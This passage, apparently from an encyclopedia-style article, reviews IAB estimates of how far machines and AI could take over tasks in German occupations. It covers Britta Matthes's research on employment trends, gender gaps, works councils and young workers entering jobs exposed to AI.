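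They nevertheless consider the method reliable overall, because its results largely agree with independent measures. Pascal Heß, Simon Janssen and Ute Leber compared them with values developed by the American economist Michael Webb. In their own analysis, Kropp and colleagues found that recent changes in the potentials fit an International Labour Organization indicator of how AI affects occupations. This agreement makes the ranking of occupations more credible but cannot confirm the size of the potentials, so there is better evidence that accountants are more exposed than nurses than there is for any particular percentage. Users of the IAB's Job-Futuromat can change the list of tasks to match their own job and see how the result changes. This helps account for differences between jobs, but it does not correct a wrong judgement about a task.

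### Other German estimates

Rather than rely on their figure of 42%, Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn made a second calculation from workers' reports of what they did in their own jobs. On this basis, only 12% of German jobs had a high probability of automation. This is close to the 15% that Dengler and Matthes published in the same year, but the 12% concerns the future of individual jobs, while the 15% concerns tasks that machines could already do in an occupation as experts describe it. Both studies suggest that estimates for whole occupations are too high, because most people in an exposed occupation also do things that a machine cannot.

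In *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn later criticised predictions of mass unemployment in general. They argued that researchers often greatly overestimate how many jobs technology could automate, and that firms leave many of the possibilities unused. Dengler and Matthes had already made the second point in 2015 and 2018, when they wrote that economic, ethical and legal obstacles leave the potentials only partly used. They address the first by counting only technology that is already available. This removes speculation about future inventions, but coders can still overestimate what existing products do.

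A newer estimate, by Fregin, Koch and colleagues (2023) in *On the Automation of Job Tasks*, used patents to measure German employees' exposure to AI separately from their exposure to other software. Highly educated employees with high incomes were the most exposed to AI, but less exposed to other software. The IAB's 2022 round, in which experts had the lowest substitution potential, measured something different. The substitution potential covers all the technology available at a given date, including industrial robots and ordinary office programs, and exposure to a technology does not necessarily mean that it could replace the worker. The change between rounds is a better comparison. Between 2019 and 2022, when generative AI was the main new technology, the potential of expert occupations rose the most, which agrees with the patent study. Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus cite that study in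 their 2024 report when they warn against expecting automation to solve shortages of skilled workers.

The 38% for 2022 is the share of employees in occupations above the 70% line. Even in those occupations some core tasks usually remain, and none of the IAB's figures is a forecast of job losses. Dengler and Matthes gave the same warning about the 15% in 2015. A forecast would also need assumptions about investment, prices, demand and new kinds of work. Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, made such a projection for the IAB. According to the summary by Kropp and colleagues, AI eliminates about as many jobs as it creates in this projection, but considerably changes which industries and qualifications the economy needs.

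### An update for 2025

IAB's project page for the 2019 round, *Aktualisierung der Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen durch Digitalisierung in Deutschland*, described the institute's first estimates as a snapshot of the technology and occupations of their time. The same is now true of the 2022 figures. The 2024 report said that generative AI could not yet argue systematically or recognise connections, and that AI-written code was still quite prone to error. The first claim is no longer true, since AI models now produce long mathematical proofs in which every step has to follow from the ones before. Judgements like these affect which tasks the coders count as replaceable, especially in expert occupations, so the 35.8% for experts is probably the most outdated of the four averages.

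The IAB is due to finish its update for 2025 in March 2027, and no early results appear to have come out by December 2026. In their 2026 report, Kropp and colleagues still used the 2022 potentials, which reflect judgements about what machines could do that year. They combined these with employment figures for 2024 and calculated an average potential of 55.0% for Germany.

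## What happened to employment, and Matthes's views on AI and work

Between 2013 and 2016, employment in Germany grew more slowly, on average, in occupations where machines could do more of the work. Matthes (2019) presented this result, from her 2018 research with Dengler, in a talk in Bamberg titled *Substituierbarkeit von Berufen*. In *Digitalisierung und Gleichstellung am Arbeitsmarkt*, Matthes (2020) compared the substitution potential of occupations in 2013 with their employment growth over the next three years, separately for women (960 observations) and men (1,074 observations).

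| Factors held constant | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.125 | −0.085 |
| Age, schooling, nationality and working time | −0.075 | −0.056 |
| A longer list that includes industry | −0.035 | −0.080 |

Each figure shows how much lower employment growth, measured in logarithms, was in an occupation with a potential of 100% than in one with a potential of zero. The first figure for women means that each additional ten percentage points of potential was associated with about 1.25% less growth. With nothing held constant, women's employment is predicted to have grown by about 10% where machines could do none of the core tasks and shrunk by about 3% where they could do all of them. Predicted growth is negative only above a potential of about 78%. For men, predicted growth is about 9% at a potential of zero and falls to zero at 100%.

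This correlation does not prove that machines slowed the growth. Many women work in health care and education, where potentials are low and employment would probably have grown anyway, because the population is ageing and the country needs more childcare. Once Matthes took industry and other factors into account, the association for women fell to less than a third of its original size. The association for men hardly changed, so industry does not explain it, but something else might, such as foreign competition or a shortage of applicants. Even without these adjustments, the potentials account for only 17% of the variation in women's employment growth and 8% of the variation in men's. The calculation also does not include whether employers bought any machines.

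Dengler, Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Matthes returned to the question in December 2020, comparing automation potential with employment trends and shortages of skilled workers. According to Zika and colleagues' summary, occupations with automatable tasks had not lost jobs but tended to grow more slowly. Employment grew strongly even in some occupations with very high automation potential.

### What firms did with new technology

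A better test is to compare workers in firms that adopted new technology with workers in firms that did not. Genz, Gregory, Janser, Lehmer and Matthes (2021) did this in *How Do Workers Adjust When Firms Adopt New Technologies?* They asked firms which digital technologies they had adopted and linked the answers to social security records. Depending on the technology, workers in the adopting firms had more stable employment and faster wage growth. The gains came mainly from technologies that service firms used, and experts in IT-related jobs benefited most.

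Firms that invest may already be doing better than others, which would make the technology look more beneficial than it was. The comparison also follows people who already had a job, so if a firm keeps its staff but stops hiring beginners, those beginners do not appear in it.

The IAB is still working on its ten-year review of how far firms have realised the automation potentials. The correlations don't show whether a firm automated a task and cut jobs, automated it and gave its staff other work, or never automated it. If the project can separate these cases, it could show whether employment grew more slowly because of automation. It could also test the coders' judgements, since a task they called automatable in 2013 that no firm has since automated may have been harder to automate than they thought. But generative AI spread only towards the end of these ten years, so the results will mostly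 concern older technology.

Employees can start using AI chatbots at work without asking anyone, unlike earlier machines such as robots, which an employer has to buy. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2025), Melanie Arntz (now the IAB's deputy director), Matthes and eight colleagues studied this using DiWaBe 2.0, a survey of employees about AI and other technologies at work. Most respondents had used AI tools, but far fewer used them often. Where the employer had introduced the tools, employees used them more often, received more training and reported larger productivity gains. But formal introduction did not bring AI to a wider range of workers. Highly skilled employees used it most, whether or not their employer had introduced it.

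These results make it harder to measure whether firms realise their automation potential. Employers do not know about all the AI use in their firms, so surveys of employers probably understate it. If an employee uses a chatbot to finish a report an hour early, the employer may not notice the gain, let alone reduce staff because of it.

### Why people still do automatable tasks

According to Matthes, people still do automatable tasks because of obstacles such as cost, law and ethics, which the substitution potential leaves out. Employers also tend to keep workers who are more flexible than the machine or do better work. In *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Berufssegmenten 2019*, Pfahl and Unrau (2023) quote a further reason from a 2021 report by Dengler and Matthes, that human work can have a value of its own.

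Employment does not necessarily fall when an employer automates a task. In her Bamberg talk, Matthes pointed out that automation can lower prices and so raise demand, and that new products and services create jobs. The strength of these effects varies by product. If a 10% price cut raises sales by 20%, a firm may need more workers, but if customers already buy all they want, it will need fewer.

In her 2020 talk, she added that technology only sets a framework and that people negotiate how to use it. The need to invest and the power to bargain differ between firms and occupations, and therefore also between women and men. For example, on her list of the most automatable occupations, skilled workers in tax advice had an automation potential of 100% in 2016 and those in metal production 99%. The tax workers' median pay was 2,621 euros and the metalworkers' was 3,632 euros, so an employer would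 save more by replacing a metalworker if the machines cost the same. Women made up 80% of the tax workers and less than 7% of the metalworkers.

In many German firms, part of this negotiation takes place with the works council, a body elected by the employees that has legal rights to information, consultation and a say in some decisions. In *Do German works councils counter or foster the implementation of digital technologies?*, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) used the IAB's survey of establishments and found that those with a works council had less digital technology than comparable ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, works councils encouraged the use of such technology. This may be because employee representatives support machines that relieve people of heavy work and are more cautious about others. If so, the same automation potential can lead to different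 results in two firms that have the same technology available.

### Women and men

In the early rounds, men had a higher average substitution potential than women, both overall and at every requirement level. Pfahl and Unrau, who publish gender data for WSI, a research institute linked to the trade unions, report an average of 55% for men and 49% for women in 2019. The IAB reported in 2022 that 40% of men worked in high-potential occupations, compared with 34% of all employees in the 2019 round.

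The averages do not show the large differences between kinds of work. In business management and organisation, women's automation potential was 20 percentage points higher than men's, because women more often did the clerical jobs. The most common occupation among women, office clerk, had a high potential, while the second most common, childcare worker, had a potential of zero.

Matthes did not regard women's lower average automation potential as a clear advantage. She noted that automation creates jobs in the occupations that build the machines, where few women work. Employment was also growing in occupations with low automation potential, where more women work, but many of these pay badly. Digital technology can reduce heavy physical work and make it easier to work from home, which gives couples and employers a reason to renegotiate who does what. In her view, the technology does not determine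 the outcome, and an occupation's tasks can change while people still think of it as women's work.

By September 2024, Burkert, Grienberger, Matthes and Röhrig were reporting that digital and AI technologies were increasingly changing women's work too. One would expect this, because generative AI deals with text and office tasks, which women do more often than they operate industrial machines.

In May 2025, Arntz, Brüll, Burkert and Matthes reported that women also used AI at work much less often than men. In an April 2026 interview, Matthes and her three co-authors on the *Digital Gender Gap* study described AI as a key resource that women and men do not use equally. BIBB adds that younger and highly qualified employees also use AI more often, and warns that this could widen existing inequalities. A woman in an office job may therefore be at a disadvantage both because AI can do more of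 her tasks and because she has less practice in using it. The lack of practice is easier to change, through training and access during working hours. This matters particularly for part-time staff, whom Burkert and Matthes include in a 2026 chapter on generative AI and inequality.

### The Job-Futuromat and advice to politicians

Besides the Job-Futuromat, regional reports bring the estimates to the public by applying them to local labour markets, where the average depends largely on the mix of industries. In 2016, Buch, Dengler and Matthes concluded that Saarland, Thuringia and Baden-Württemberg had the greatest need to adapt. IAB's *Digitalisierung der Arbeit*, a talk based on a report for northern Germany, warned that an occupation's automation potential does not show how its employment will develop. This warning is compatible with the weak correlation across all occupations, and is more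 useful to someone looking up a single job.

The public figures can also be years out of date. When IAB (2023) presented the potentials and the Job-Futuromat in Wetzlar in September 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, the latest figures were still for 2019.

In June 2018 the Bundestag set up a commission on vocational training in the digital world of work, and IAB researchers advised it repeatedly:

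- In December 2018, Leber and Matthes (2018), in *Berufe und berufliche Aus- und Weiterbildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt*, used the Job-Futuromat to show that a job's potential depends on the tasks at the particular workplace. Their example came from warehouse work, with tasks such as sorting, packing and loading.
- IAB statement 1/2019, by Kruppe, Leber, Matthes and 15 colleagues, answered the commission's questions about initial and further training.
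- Statement 11/2019, by Matthes, Dauth and colleagues (2019), in *Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt*, answered its questions for the hearing of 11 February 2019.
- Statement 2/2019, by Dengler (2019), in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen und Veränderbarkeit von Berufsbildern*, records a talk that she gave to one of its project groups on 11 March 2019.

Dengler told the project group that between 2013 and 2016 technology had advanced faster than employees' tasks had changed. Some occupations had kept up. Nurses, for instance, did less administrative work than before, so the automation potential of nursing fell. Most new tasks since 2013 involved either direct use of digital technology, such as simulation software, or quality and process management. She expected very few occupations to disappear and called training one of the greatest challenges.

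### Matthes on the future of occupations

Matthes has kept this view since the arrival of generative AI. In March 2026 she and Gerd Zika wrote in IAB-Forum that almost all existing occupations have a future if their tasks adapt to new technology and other changes. The headline of an interview with her and Grienberger that May was a call to think about the opportunities that AI creates instead of what it might take away. In July, in the Stuttgarter Zeitung interview *Arbeitsmarktforscherin über KI*, she called the idea that occupations disappear "a big misunderstanding".

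In the March article, on careers advice, Matthes and Zika argue that young people need detailed information about occupations more than fixed lists of "jobs of the future". The IAB's figures support them. A list drawn up in 2013 might well have recommended dental technology, which had a low automation potential then but a very high one by 2022. A school-leaver who relied on the list would have been in the occupation for only a few years when that happened. A low potential today is therefore weak evidence about an occupation's prospects over a forty-year working life, and it may be wiser to ask whether the occupation suits the person and offers room to take on new tasks.

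Her position implies that, for people already at work, training matters more than changing occupation. In recent years, German employees have moved away from routine tasks mostly while staying in their occupations. Wages rose clearly in occupations whose tasks changed a lot but stagnated or fell behind in those that remained highly routine. In a 2018 interview, Matthes and Dengler recommended combining workers' experience with new digital skills, which favours training people in the job they know. However, employees with many routine tasks, who have the most to gain from training, take part in it less often than others.

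Matthes also sees unused ability among people without formal qualifications. In January 2026, she, Burkert and Röhrig wrote that this group is very mixed and that a considerable number have high or even very high measured skills. Because German employers rely so heavily on certificates, many of these people cannot show what they can do. Matthes and her colleagues regard them as potential skilled workers, which matters because Germany's workforce is shrinking. Zika and colleagues cite a projection that 4.0 million jobs will disappear by 2040 and 3.1 million new ones will appear, mainly because of the ageing population. AI could fill part of the gap, but they warn against expecting too much.

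### People entering work, and the case for larger losses

An occupation can keep its name, its training course and most of its tasks but still employ fewer people, for example if firms hire half as many beginners. Beginners often learn the harder tasks by doing the simpler ones, which may be the first that a firm gives to AI. A Bundestag document cites a survey by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, in which 14% of firms already used AI for tasks that people entering work typically do. Another 40% expected AI to take over such tasks within three years. Among firms that already used AI, almost 20% thought it would be easy to replace some graduates with less qualified staff who use AI.

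These are employers' expectations, and firms often change their plans. Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker (2026), in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, looked at actual employment and found no general decline due to AI. They compared full-time employment since 2022 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. According to IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), employment among people aged 30 to 39 grew almost 6 percentage points more in the highly exposed occupations than in the others. Among those aged 40 to 64, it grew about 5 points more. Among people aged 20 to 29, employment fell by 1.2 points more in the highly exposed occupations.

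The link between exposure and employment among young people was not statistically significant, but it grew stronger over time. The weak economy had a clearer effect. Between 2022 and 2025, young people's employment fell by 4.2% in occupations in struggling sectors, and Schlenker concluded that AI had probably played a rather minor part. A month earlier, in the interview *Wie stark KI Berufseinsteiger unter Druck setzt* (Lohner, 2026), Schlenker had said that generative AI could compete with young people in particular, while older employees could benefit. He advised beginners not to panic.

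In exposed occupations, people in their thirties did better than their age group elsewhere and people in their twenties did worse, a difference of about 7 points that deserves more attention than the 1.2 points alone. AI could have caused this by making experienced workers more productive and reducing the need for beginners, but it could also have happened because cautious employers stopped hiring in a weak economy and kept the staff they had.

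The warning signs were in manufacturing and in occupations that do not usually require a degree, where higher exposure went with falling employment among people in their twenties, even though these occupations are less exposed on average than graduate ones. Public debate has concentrated on graduates, but in Germany many people enter such occupations through an apprenticeship. If firms offer fewer apprenticeships, young people lose both a job and the certificate they need for later job moves. Matthes's research profile lists an ongoing project called "Different Mines, Same Canaries?", which uses detailed data to study AI's effects on the German labour market. The title apparently refers to a 2025 American study that found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

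Forecasts for the whole economy are less alarming, though they depend on their assumptions. In the scenario by Zika and colleagues, AI raises annual growth by 0.8 percentage points over 15 years and leaves the total number of jobs about the same. Around 1.6 million jobs disappear or are created. IT and information services have about 110,000 more workers than they would without the additional AI, while business services have about 120,000 fewer. In the long run, job losses are largest among experts. The total stays level mainly because the researchers assume that AI leads to new kinds of business that need staff. Without these, the losses would be larger.

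IWH (2026), the economic research institute in Halle, argues that exposure alone does not determine the effect on jobs. Workers whose skills AI complements can gain from it, while those whose work it mainly replaces are at greater risk. Matthes's optimism depends on people continuing to find tasks that technology complements. They did so when computers took over routine work, because analytic and interactive tasks remained. Generative AI can now do some of those tasks too, which makes the slow and mild adjustment after 2013 a less reliable guide to the next ten years.
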